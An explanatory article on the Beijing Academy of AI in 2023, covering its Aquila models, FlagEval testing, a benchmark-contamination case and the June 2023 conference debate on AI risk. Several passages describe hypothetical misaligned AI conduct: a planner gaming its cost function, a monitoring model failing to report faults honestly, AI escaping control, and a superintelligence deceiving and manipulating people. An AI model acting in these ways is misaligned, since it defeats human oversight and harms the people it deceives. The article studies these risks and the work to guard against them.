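# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and AI safety in 2023

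## What was BAAI when ChatGPT appeared?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, in Chinese Zhiyuan) is a non-profit research laboratory that China's science ministry and the city of Beijing founded in November 2018. It built some of the first Chinese large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and write. BAAI also runs one of the country's main AI conferences. In June 2023, about half a year after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, BAAI devoted a full day of the conference to the dangers of advanced AI, with speakers from leading Western laboratories and Chinese universities. It is less clear whether BAAI's own work reflected the same concern.

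### Between the universities and the companies

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018), a Peking University notice, reports that the science minister and the city's mayor attended. A national AI plan of 2017 had set broad goals and left ministries and cities to work out the steps. Beijing responded with the Zhiyuan Action Plan, and BAAI's job was to carry it out. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists BAAI's backers as Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and companies including Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. VentureBeat put the city's contribution for 2018 and 2019 at 340 million yuan, or about $53 million.

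At first, BAAI was as much a funder of outside researchers as a laboratory. Under the Zhiyuan Scholars Plan, it intended to support 300 leading AI researchers over three years with a stipend, data and a free choice of subject, apart from an unpublished list of excluded topics. By January 2020, DigiChina counted 65 scholars, only four of whom worked in the private sector. The Beijing Municipal Government credited BAAI with assisting more than 1,470 papers in its first three years. Many of these presumably came from scholars working at their home universities, since BAAI had only about 100 staff even in 2023.

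Some call BAAI the "Whampoa Academy of AI", after the military academy of the 1920s that trained many of modern China's commanders. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* attributes the nickname to BAAI's mission of training people who go on to do important work in the field. BAAI has also produced companies, but Huang Tiejun, its first director, called them a by-product in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025). He described BAAI's task there as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". In a 2026 interview, Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he argued that a professor who wants to build a large system can spend a year finding the money and the team, while a company prefers to wait until someone else has shown that a method works.

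Huang, a computer scientist at Peking University, still held the post in 2023. English sources call the same job dean, president or director. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, was vice-director for academic work and the public face of BAAI's language models. Well before it had a large model, BAAI had a research centre for AI ethics and safety under Zeng Yi. In May 2019 the centre released the Beijing AI Principles on how people should develop, use and govern AI. DigiChina counted these among the first guidelines from a Chinese government-backed body to address privacy, freedom and rights, but also found them vague.

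### WuDao and its 1.75 trillion parameters

The first WuDao models came out in March 2021, in four branches. One of them, Wen Hui, could write poems and produce captioned images, and BAAI reported near-human results for its poetry, according to Tsinghua University. WuDao 2.0 followed on 1 June 2021. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021) reported that BAAI presented it as "the world's largest ever", based on its 1.75 trillion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of the day, had 175 billion, and Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion. WuDao 2.0 was trained on 4.9 terabytes of text and images, including 1.2 terabytes each of Chinese and English text, according to the South China Morning Post. Tang told the launch audience that the aim was a machine that thinks like a human and passes the Turing test, the Global Times reported.

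A parameter is an adjustable number inside a neural network. To train a network, developers show it an example, compare its guess with the right answer, and adjust the parameters so that the next guess is slightly better. More parameters give a model more room to store patterns. Larger models usually do better than smaller ones of the same design, given enough data and computing power.

The tenfold gap in parameters between WuDao 2.0 and GPT-3 is misleading because the two models had different designs. GPT-3 is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every piece of text. WuDao 2.0 was sparse, so it used only some of its parameters at a time. Tsinghua KEG, the university group that helped to build it, described it as a mixture of 480 "experts", which are sub-networks that share the work. A small gating network sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. A post on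 the developer site SegmentFault describes a set-up in which the gate picks two. If WuDao 2.0 ran that way, and if nearly all its parameters were in the experts, it used roughly 7 billion parameters on each token, which would make it much smaller than GPT-3 by this measure.

The same launch gave a second reason to be cautious about judging models by parameter count. One component, a language model called GLM, had 10 billion parameters, and its makers said it matched a Microsoft model with 17 billion. Ability also depends on design, data and training time, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

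The parameter count reflected some real engineering. Splitting a model of that size across many processors is hard, and BAAI's researchers wrote and released a software system for it, FastMoE. According to the Tsinghua University account, it was the first of its kind to work with PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit. Introducing an interview with two of its authors, Zeta Alpha (2021) reasonably wrote that the parameter number "is not a success by itself", but that there was a lot of technology behind it. The model's builders seem to have agreed. In December 2021, six months after the record, Tsinghua KEG began planning GLM-130B, a model with less than a tenth as many parameters, because the group wanted high accuracy in both Chinese and English. The start-up Zhipu AI later used the letters GLM in the names of its chatbots.

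### What ChatGPT changed

When ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, BAAI had four years of public money, a wide network of scholars and more experience with large models than almost anyone else in China. But it did not have a product that ordinary people talked to every day. ChatGPT showed that such a product could exist. According to Huang, companies wait for this kind of proof.

Kai-Fu Lee, formerly of Microsoft, founded the AI startup 01.AI in March 2023. In April, Wang Xiaochuan, who had run the search company Sogou, founded Baichuan with $50 million in seed money, nearly as much as Beijing had given BAAI in its first two years. Baichuan raised another $300 million in October. BAAI could not outspend such companies. It kept building models, and in June 2023 it released WuDao 3.0, a family of open models that included the Aquila language models and a testing system called FlagEval.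 But BAAI was now one builder among many, and its standing depended more than before on its openness and its ability to bring people together. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) records the event's nickname, the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television variety show that much of China watches at New Year.

The argument about risk, which uses some specialized terms, changed over the same months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. AGI could lead to superintelligence through repeated self-improvement, in which a system designs a better version of itself, that version does the same, and ability grows faster than people can follow. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

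Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers train a model on examples and ratings, and a model can do well on those while having learned something other than what they wanted. In a weak system this is a nuisance, since somebody notices and corrects it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system, so a mistake in alignment becomes permanent. Frontier AI risk is a broader term that covers large-scale harm from the most capable systems, whether through loss of control or misuse.

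Before 2023, neither of China's two leading AI conferences had held a dedicated discussion of frontier risk. The World AI Conference in Shanghai drew more than 170,000 people in its first year, 2018, and BAAI's own conference began in 2019 with 1,500, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). Individual scientists had raised the subject. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, touched on it in talks from about 2020, and Huang co-wrote a paper on it in 2021. That September, an expert committee of the science ministry asked that AI remain "always under human control". But the two AI regulations that China introduced over the following year dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the evaluations they required tested for forbidden or harmful content. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views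 on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that extreme risks stayed on the margins of both technical and policy debate until ChatGPT.

The subject then became central within about six months. Yao spoke about it more often and more urgently, and Huang and a former president of Baidu raised it in public. Sixth Tone noted that BAAI's 2023 conference was the first in its series to devote a full day to the risks of AGI. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, also said that interest took off after ChatGPT's launch. The evidence that ChatGPT caused the change is mostly the timing, which fits well. The earlier papers and talks suggest that some people were already worried but had a small audience.

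### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate in this debate because it means both safety and security, which English-speaking specialists usually distinguish. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) defines AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as the prevention of attacks on the systems themselves. Chinese officials also use *anquan* for the control of political content.

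The rules for chatbots show how this complicates translation. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a document with an English title beginning "Basic security requirements". Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. They explained in a note that they chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate sabotage. The choice is defensible, but a reader who sees "safety" in the title and thinks of runaway machines will be surprised to find guidance on how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system.

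Safety work can also be mistaken for security work. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Huang co-wrote, is about AGI that people cannot interpret, rely on or control. English-speaking researchers would readily call this safety, but the English title makes it sound like a paper about hacking.

Analysts disagree about how much the ambiguity hides. China Media Project (2025) warned against the growing Western belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. It mainly cited a set of Chinese standards from March 2025 that lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to those standards, so *anquan* probably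 has a similar meaning in the pledge. Sheehan had looked at a different text, a Communist Party decision of July 2024. It calls for AI *anquan* oversight in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and deals with AI-generated content elsewhere, so he concluded that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind in that passage.

Both readings seem sound for the documents they concern, and both rely on context because the word alone doesn't show which meaning is intended. Likewise, a laboratory's *anquan* score may measure rudeness, political obedience or dangerous ability, and the only way to find out is to read the test questions.

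### BAAI since then

Huang has since moved up to chairman. Wang Zhongyuan was director by October 2024, when BAAI released Emu3, a model that handles text, images and video, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024). Emu3 turns pictures and video into tokens, like words, and predicts the next one, whereas most image generators start from random noise and clean it up step by step. *Nature* published the work in February 2026. According to Geopolitechs, this single method did about as well as leading specialised systems at understanding and generating images, and a version adapted for robots performed competitively on a standard test of long manipulation tasks. *Emu3.5* (Cui, Wang et al., 2025) describes a successor trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from internet videos. Huang now holds that AGI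 already exists in a loose sense, and that the priority is "engineering and scaling".

BAAI has been under American export restrictions since 25 March 2025, when the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), accuses BAAI of acquiring and trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. It does not name any model, chip or military customer. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial, and the restrictions also cover certain goods made outside the United States.

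## What did BAAI build and test in 2023, and how much of it concerned safety?

BAAI's main release of 2023 was WuDao 3.0, which Huang Tiejun announced on 9 June, the first day of the annual conference. The release included the Aquila language models, FlagEval, and a series of models for images and video. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) reported that the WuDao models were now fully open source. Almost none of this work dealt with loss of control or other large-scale dangers. BAAI did some more everyday safety work, mostly by choosing the text its models learned from.

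### Aquila and the case for open models

The Aquila family had base models with 7 and 33 billion parameters, a chat version of each, and AquilaCode, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns written descriptions into programs. A base model continues a text, and developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on requests and good answers, a step known as fine-tuning. Only the smaller models were ready at first, and BAAI's early model card marked the two larger ones as coming soon.

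BAAI trained Aquila from scratch on Chinese and English text. About 40% of the text was Chinese, so that the model would not learn about China through translation. BAAI released the code under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, and the weights (the trained parameters) under its own licence, which allows commercial use with some restrictions.

*林咏华：打造基座大模型等同于AI中的CPU，以开源、评测推动产业落地* (Li, 2023) reports on a public lecture that BAAI's chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, gave on 20 June. She counted 11 open Chinese language models from the first five months of the year, and only one chat model among them allowed commercial use. She put the full cost of a 30-billion-parameter model at about 20 million yuan and wanted to spare companies from each paying it.

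At the launch, Huang said that no single institution or company had a monopoly on large models, and that organisations and countries should build the underlying technology together. BAAI also gave away COIG, a set of Chinese examples for fine-tuning. Its first phase had 191,000 entries. The second was to combine more than 1,800 existing datasets and, according to Synced, involve manually rewriting 390 million entries. That is too many to rewrite one at a time, so people presumably rewrote templates that software then applied. BAAI later made another model, BGE, free for commercial use, as Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post.

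The openness had limits. The European Open Source AI Index's *AquilaChat* entry, which covers a later and larger model in the family, notes that BAAI's licence is not approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. It also found no disclosure of the examples BAAI used for fine-tuning.

BAAI also claimed that Aquila was the first open-source language model to combine knowledge in both languages, a commercial licence and compliance with Chinese data rules. It based the compliance claim on the sources of its Chinese web text, which came from more than 10,000 sites, over 99% of them domestic. Lin said that such sites are registered with the state, which she thought made their content more trustworthy. She contrasted this with Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train on, where only 17% of the sources of Chinese text were domestic.

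Lin also saw this as the way a model acquires human values. She said that the base model gets its values from its training text and largely determines whether later answers are positive and free of bias. She is partly right, since a model trained on less abuse will probably produce less of it. But choosing reputable sources does nothing to limit what a model can do with what it learns from them, such as chemistry from an accurate textbook on a registered website.

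### Aquila2 and the leaked test questions

BAAI released the second version, Aquila2, on 12 October 2023 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. An experimental 70-billion-parameter model followed in November. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that let BAAI change the mix of data during training. BAAI trained the 34-billion-parameter model first on ordinary web text, then added more specialised knowledge, and finished with material in question-and-answer form. The model learned from about 1.8 trillion tokens in all.

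It did well for its size, averaging 72.20 against 67.98 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had twice as many parameters. (The text of the report also gives an average of 68.09, but the 20 scores in its table average 72.20.) This average gives a point gained at sorting product reviews the same weight as a point gained at programming. BAAI's own 70-billion-parameter model scored 66.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that the budget ran short, so the larger model was trained on too little text in the early phases.

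BAAI removed Aquila2's GSM8K scores after discovering that GSM8K test questions had got into the model's training data. GSM8K is a collection of school-level maths word problems that developers use to test whether a model can reason through several steps. A model trained on the questions can score well through memorisation, so the result no longer measures reasoning. BAAI traced the leak to a mathematical dataset of more than two million samples.

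Lin had warned in June that many exam questions had already leaked into training data, making such tests unreliable. Within four months, her own institution had the same problem. BAAI did report the leak itself, and bpHigh used its notice as evidence when entering the models in a public register of such cases, in *Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination*. The technical report points to other tests as a remedy, but the two it names cover translation and Chinese pronouns, so they can't show how good Aquila2 was at maths.

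The report covers safety in less detail. Staff labelled examples of risky text, such as content about illegal activity, private data, harmful advice and advertising. BAAI then used these labels to train a filter, which removed about 3% of the text from sources BAAI already trusted. An appendix headed "Alignment Evaluation" compares chat models on ordinary tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions. In the main results, the closest thing to a safety score is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The 34-billion-parameter model came fourth of 11 on this test, and the 70-billion-parameter model came second from last.

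BAAI may have trained its chat models to refuse dangerous requests. The model card for the first AquilaChat mentions reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well in training. Developers often use this method to teach refusals, but they also use it to make answers more helpful, and BAAI didn't say what it used the method for.

### How FlagEval scores a model

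BAAI launched FlagEval, a platform for testing anyone's models, alongside Aquila. It sorts tests by the capability being tested, the task the model performs, and the metric, meaning what testers measure about the answers. At launch BAAI advertised more than 30 capabilities, 5 tasks and 4 kinds of metric. Multiplying these numbers gives the claimed "over 600 evaluation dimensions."

Synced described the three dimensions differently, as accuracy, efficiency and robustness. Those look like kinds of metric, so they would all belong to one dimension. BAAI's later project page, *FlagEval evaluation platform*, lists capabilities, tasks and categories of metric as the dimensions. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval*, a 2026 project that uses FlagEval's website, calls them "Capacity – Task – Metrics". The figure of 600 is only possible if these are the three dimensions.

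In an example with invented numbers, one cell of the grid could combine common-sense reasoning as the capability, multiple-choice questions as the task and accuracy as the metric.

1. The testers pick a dataset that fits, say 1,000 questions about everyday situations, each with four possible answers.
2. They give the model each question and record the letter it chooses.
3. A program compares the letters with the answer key. If 720 match, the score for this cell is 72%.
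4. For the neighbouring robustness cell, the testers add spelling mistakes to the same questions and run them again. If the model now gets 650 right, the mistakes have cost it seven percentage points.

BAAI used the same procedure to test Aquila2. On objective tests, the model could produce only one token, which was always the most probable one. On subjective tests, such as writing an essay, it could use up to 512 tokens. Essays have no answer key, so people have to grade them. Lin said that BAAI had tried using ChatGPT to help the graders, but that AI assistance still gave results that were far off in many cases.

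The 600 dimensions relied on 22 datasets with 84,433 questions. There were fewer datasets than capabilities, so some datasets must have covered several dimensions or some dimensions must have had no data. The figure of 600 therefore reflects the size of the grid more than the amount of evidence in it.

BAAI was also in the awkward position of evaluating its own model. Lin cited FlagEval results to argue that AquilaChat had reached the best performance with about half the training data of other models. BAAI may well have been right, but the claim would have been more convincing from a tester with no model of its own.

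### Which harms did the tests cover?

Neither Synced's account of the launch nor an early BAAI project page names any kind of harm that FlagEval measured. The tools on that page test how well models match pictures to text, draw what a user asks for, and understand Chinese words and sentences. Robustness tests have some bearing on safety, since a system that fails over a typo is unreliable, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is.

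A fuller list comes from BAAI's user manual of July 2024, more than a year after the launch. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes, reproduces the manual's section on "Safety and values". The section has 17 headings. Seven are about protecting the state and the social order, including the national image, ideology and the socialist economic system. Five deal with ethics and morals, including family virtues, under which a model should encourage thrift at home and help between neighbours. The remaining five, most of which would be familiar to a Western safety institute, cover cyberattacks, crime, physical and mental harm, privacy and discrimination.

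All 17 concern what a model writes, and none tests whether the model could cause harm on its own or escape human control, for instance by copying itself to a server its developer can't access. If the 2024 version lacked such a test, the launch version almost certainly did too.

BAAI also tested its models outside the FlagEval grid. According to Lin, the best version of a model went on to a "red team" of people who had not worked on it. They acted as users and asked it a wide range of questions, including malicious ones, to see how it responded. This was probably the most direct safety test that BAAI ran on its own models in 2023. Lin gave no results, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the test was or what BAAI changed afterwards.

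This was not unusually lax for the time. Britain and the United States only set up their safety institutes in late 2023, and the survey identified only the British one as developing tests for escape from control. A model with 7 billion parameters was also far too weak to escape human control. The gap matters more for FlagEval, because it was a public platform also meant for other people's models, which were getting stronger.

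### What the July 2023 rules required

China issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, a month after Aquila came out. The measures require a company to test a public chatbot before launch and submit it for review by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet censor and now its leading AI regulator. These duties fall on the service provider, so a company that built a chatbot on Aquila would have had to get it through the review. This helps explain why BAAI advertised the origin of its data so prominently.

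The standards committee TC260 published the details of the testing later, in guidance issued in February 2024. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists bias, privacy, copyright and political control of content among the guidance's subjects. The guidance also encourages companies to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no tests for them. The first draft of the national standard meant to follow the guidance omitted the passage on long-term risks.

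In a content test, for example, an examiner asks a chatbot to write a computer virus, and the chatbot passes if it refuses. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the examiner gives the model tools and a practice network and measures whether it can break in. A model that passes the first test may still be able to break into the network.

This is especially important for open models like Aquila, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model again and may be able to remove its refusals while keeping its abilities. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct it or switch it off, but BAAI could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

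### Has BAAI produced much safety research?

Critics can fairly say that BAAI has talked about safety more than it has worked on it. The survey of Chinese institutions called the promotion of international cooperation probably BAAI's most significant contribution, and recommended BAAI to foreign institutes as a partner for that purpose. For technical research and evaluations, the survey instead recommended the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institution, whose researchers had published SALAD-Bench, a test that covers manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

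The survey's two main examples of technical safety work by BAAI or people linked to it are the safety section of FlagEval and the 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI that Huang co-wrote. Only the FlagEval section is clearly BAAI's own work, because Huang didn't list BAAI as his affiliation on the paper. The survey relied on public sources, so it would have missed unpublished work, though such work does little to improve safety outside the organization that does it.

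BAAI has a better record on standards. It has contributed to at least three Chinese national standards, two of them on large models. Lin also chairs a working group on language model evaluation at the IEEE, an international engineering association, and safety is one of the group's four principles. If such standards contain demanding tests, they could eventually influence more models than a research paper would.

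The later evaluations only partly address the criticism. The safety section in the 2024 manual is broader than anything BAAI described at launch, but its quality is hard to judge because the descriptions set no pass mark and repeatedly call for an "appropriate" response without defining the term. In 2025 BAAI's testing team published a new framework for models that handle images and video. *FlagEvalMM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to assess understanding and generation, with tasks such as answering questions about pictures. The Eclipse project of 2026, as described, goes further. It includes safety for every type of model and aims to follow the European Union's AI Act, so European law may shape the platform's safety tests more than China's 2023 rules did.

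## What was argued about AI risk at BAAI's June 2023 conference?

BAAI launched FlagEval at a conference where speakers discussed loss of control on both main days. The event opened on 9 June 2023 in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Synced and the programme preview in LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) give 10 June as the closing date, but China Policy gives 11 June. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part, some online. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attended in person. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke by video.

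Vice science minister Wu Zhaohui spoke at the opening, mostly about work, business and growth, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, a translated newspaper report. Wu said ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of AGI and was leading a new industrial revolution. He expected AI to keep producing new forms of intelligence, including superintelligence, which would be more valuable and more disruptive. He also asked for international cooperation. Later that year, he led China's delegation to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

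The forum on safety and alignment ran throughout the second day, from 9 am until a closing talk scheduled for 4:40 pm. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, Concordia co-hosted the forum with BAAI and moderated the whole day. Concordia, which describes itself as a social enterprise with no government funding, also moderated another forum on frontier AI safety that December. The speakers included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the American laboratory Anthropic, and Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China. Huang Tiejun spoke about the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than people.

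### Could rival countries agree on rules?

Altman opened the forum by predicting that AI systems could surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within ten years. Eleven days earlier he had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At the forum he argued that people would get the benefits of such systems only if countries managed the risks together.

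He proposed that countries agree on norms and standards through an inclusive process, with the same guardrails everywhere on the use of AGI. He also proposed that they build trust, in verifiable ways, that others are developing powerful systems safely. (Synced reports him as saying "API systems", evidently a transcription error for AI or AGI.) He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, according to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023). He thought scientists could start by sharing what they learned about safety while respecting intellectual property.

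Verification is harder than the nuclear comparison suggests. Inspectors can weigh uranium and put cameras in an enrichment plant, but it is hard to tell from outside a data centre what kind of model its machines are training, and anyone with access can copy the finished model. Altman admitted that the plan was ambitious, but the published accounts of his talk don't include a method of inspection. His starting point also has a problem, because safety research is not always separate from commercial research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which gives a company a reason to keep the technique secret.

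Altman also wanted Chinese researchers to work on alignment itself. He told the audience that the problem "requires the best minds from around the world" (Bloomberg News, *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines*, 2023). One approach he suggested was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people to supervise other AI systems. Suppose a model writes a program of 50,000 lines, too long for its supervisor to read closely. A second model searches the program for faults and flags 20 suspicious lines, and the supervisor checks those. The supervisor has much less to read, but the method only works if the second model finds the faults and reports them honestly. If developers trained both models in the same way, both may well miss the same faults.

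Tegmark, who had spoken the day before, thought that fear of extinction could bring countries together. As long as governments saw AI only as a source of power, each had a reason to develop it first. Once they accept that an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill everyone, he argued, the arms race becomes a "suicide race" that nobody gains from winning. This argument depends on both governments believing in the danger, because a government that considers the risk small, or expects its own engineers to handle it, still has a reason to race.

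Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter in March, asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He assured the audience that the halt would mainly affect some Western companies, so it was easy to ask for in Beijing. He also ranked China first for regulating AI, ahead of Europe and the United States, although Chinese rules at the time did not cover the systems he feared.

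### Whose interests should a machine serve?

Andrew Yao was less sure that the machines were the main problem. In his dialogue with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, he said that people had to solve their own problems before they thought about controlling AI. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports his warning against assuming that machines are fair. Yao said a machine might try to change how people behave or, more precisely, its owner might want to change other people's behaviour and hide that intention inside a complicated program.

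This is a problem for any definition of alignment that considers only the user's intentions, because a machine could do exactly what its owner wants and still harm everyone else. Tegmark similarly distinguished getting a machine to obey its owner from getting owners to use it well, and left the second task to policy.

Yao thought that policy should be agreed on before anyone built AGI and before an arms race began. A country that believes it is about to win such a race has little reason to accept limits. Russell worried most about companies, which he said had already declared that they would keep building more powerful systems regardless of the risks. He warned that humans could lose control of their future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans.

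Russell called the language models of the day one piece of a puzzle and said that ChatGPT did not understand the world. These limits did little to reassure him, because developers don't know what is happening inside the models. They can't explain how the models work in the way that aircraft designers can explain how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air.

### Looking inside the network

Tegmark proposed to address this ignorance through mechanistic interpretability, working out part by part how a trained network produces its results. He described three levels of ambition: finding out how far to trust a network, making it more trustworthy, and extracting what it had learned to rebuild that knowledge in a program whose behaviour researchers could prove. PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) includes rough transcripts of his talk and LeCun's.

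In one of Tegmark's examples, his own group trained a small network to add numbers modulo 59, which is like telling the time on a clock with 59 hours. At first the network's internal representations of the numbers had no clear order. Then they settled into a circle, like the numbers on a clock face, and the network could suddenly solve sums it had not seen in training. In another example, a different team trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. The researchers found a representation of the 8-by-8 board and its pieces inside the model. Tegmark used this result to argue against LeCun's view that language models have no model of the world.

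Tegmark also described a weakness in a leading Go program. A member of the research team, playing without a computer's help, beat it more than half the time by luring it into surrounding his stones while he surrounded the program's. Tegmark wanted proof before trusting anything much more intelligent than himself, because a system can be far better than people at a task and still fail in a way that nobody has noticed.

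A superintelligence could write the proof, and a short program that people fully understand could check it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The logic is sound, but someone first has to state mathematically what the proof should establish. That is possible for "this program sorts a list correctly", but nobody has a formula for "this system will not harm people". Tegmark's examples were also small networks or single facts, such as where a language model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, and a method that works for those may not work for everything a large model knows.

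### LeCun's case for built-in objectives

LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought AI was "nowhere near reaching human level intelligence". A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can quickly learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, but machines could not reliably do either. He said language models miss a large part of what people know because they learn only from text.

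He also made a mathematical argument against them. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts one token at a time, adding each to the text it uses to predict the next. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this is about 37% after 100 tokens and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. LeCun concluded that the design could not be fixed, and that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use it.

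However, the formula doesn't account for correcting mistakes. A person can notice a mistake halfway through a calculation and go back, and a language model can sometimes do the same if it writes out its working. LeCun's five years end in June 2028, but in late 2026 the leading chatbots are still autoregressive.

BAAI's later work also counts against part of LeCun's argument. He said that predicting every detail of a video was essentially impossible, and asked researchers to give up generative models for that purpose. He made an exception for text, where a model chooses from a fixed list of tokens. BAAI's 2024 model, Emu3, did well by applying that approach to images and video. Its success doesn't prove that such a model understands the physical world well enough to plan in it, which was LeCun's larger concern.

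His alternative was a system that plans before it acts:

1. It observes the current state of the world.
2. It proposes a series of actions.
3. A world model, trained largely on video, predicts what those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module scores the predicted result, with a high cost for a bad one.
5. The system adjusts the plan until the cost is as low as possible, and then acts.

LeCun gave the example of a trip from New York to Beijing, where the cost could be the remaining distance. Designers could add fixed costs for safety. If injuring a pedestrian had a very high cost, the system would reject a plan to speed through a crowded street on the way to the airport. He believed that such objectives would keep even very capable machines "subservient to humans and safe", but he told the audience that no one had built the full system.

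Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, asked what would happen if the cost module did not work as specified. LeCun replied that designing it would take careful engineering but be fairly straightforward, and that developers could train some of the costs on people's ratings of the system's behaviour. He later said that, where possible, the costs should be mathematically convenient approximations of what designers really want.

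The plan looks weakest here because a planner that searches hard for the lowest cost will also find the places where the approximation is wrong. If a household robot has a cost for visible mess, pushing everything into a cupboard scores as well as tidying up. LeCun expected engineers to catch such mistakes before they released a system, and didn't think a single error would let AI take over the world.

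He compared people worried about AI to someone asking an engineer in 1930, before anyone had invented the turbojet, whether turbojets could be safe. Engineers later made them extremely reliable, but they took decades and learned from crashes. This approach works for superintelligence only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

LeCun's reassurance was also conditional. If superintelligence turned out to be an autoregressive language model, he said, "of course we should be scared because those systems are not controllable". The industry has since kept building on that design, so his talk is less reassuring in 2026 than it was in 2023.

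### Why Hinton was nervous

Geoffrey Hinton gave the forum's closing talk soon after leaving Google. He said that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to think. His reasoning started from an attempt to save electricity.

An ordinary digital computer keeps software separate from hardware. Its chips have to be precise, which uses energy, but they let a second machine run exactly the same program. Hinton had been studying a lower-energy alternative that he called mortal computation, in which a network learns to use the physical quirks of one particular device. Its knowledge is useless on any other device and is lost when the hardware fails. Human brains have the same limitation, so a teacher has to explain things slowly in words rather than copy her knowledge into a student's brain.

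Hinton proposed training such hardware with an algorithm called Forward-Forward, which avoids the standard method of passing errors backwards through a network. It did well on two small image datasets, and he hoped it would eventually help run very large networks on little power.

But Hinton also saw from the comparison how much digital systems gain from their expensive hardware. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model, give each copy different material, and combine the changes so that every copy gains what the others learned. People can't pool their experience like this. In Noema's summary, Hinton believes that digital computation is better at acquiring knowledge than biological minds and will one day prevail. The argument explains why machines could know more than any person, but it doesn't by itself show that they will reason better, or when. LeCun would add that knowledge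 from text leaves out most of the physical world.

Hinton's greatest fear was deception. He expected people to misuse AI to manipulate electorates and win wars. A superintelligence skilled at deception could also get people to do whatever it wanted. To invade a building in Washington, for example, it could persuade a crowd that going in would save democracy. Keeping a system away from weapons and machinery would therefore not be enough if it could still talk to people.

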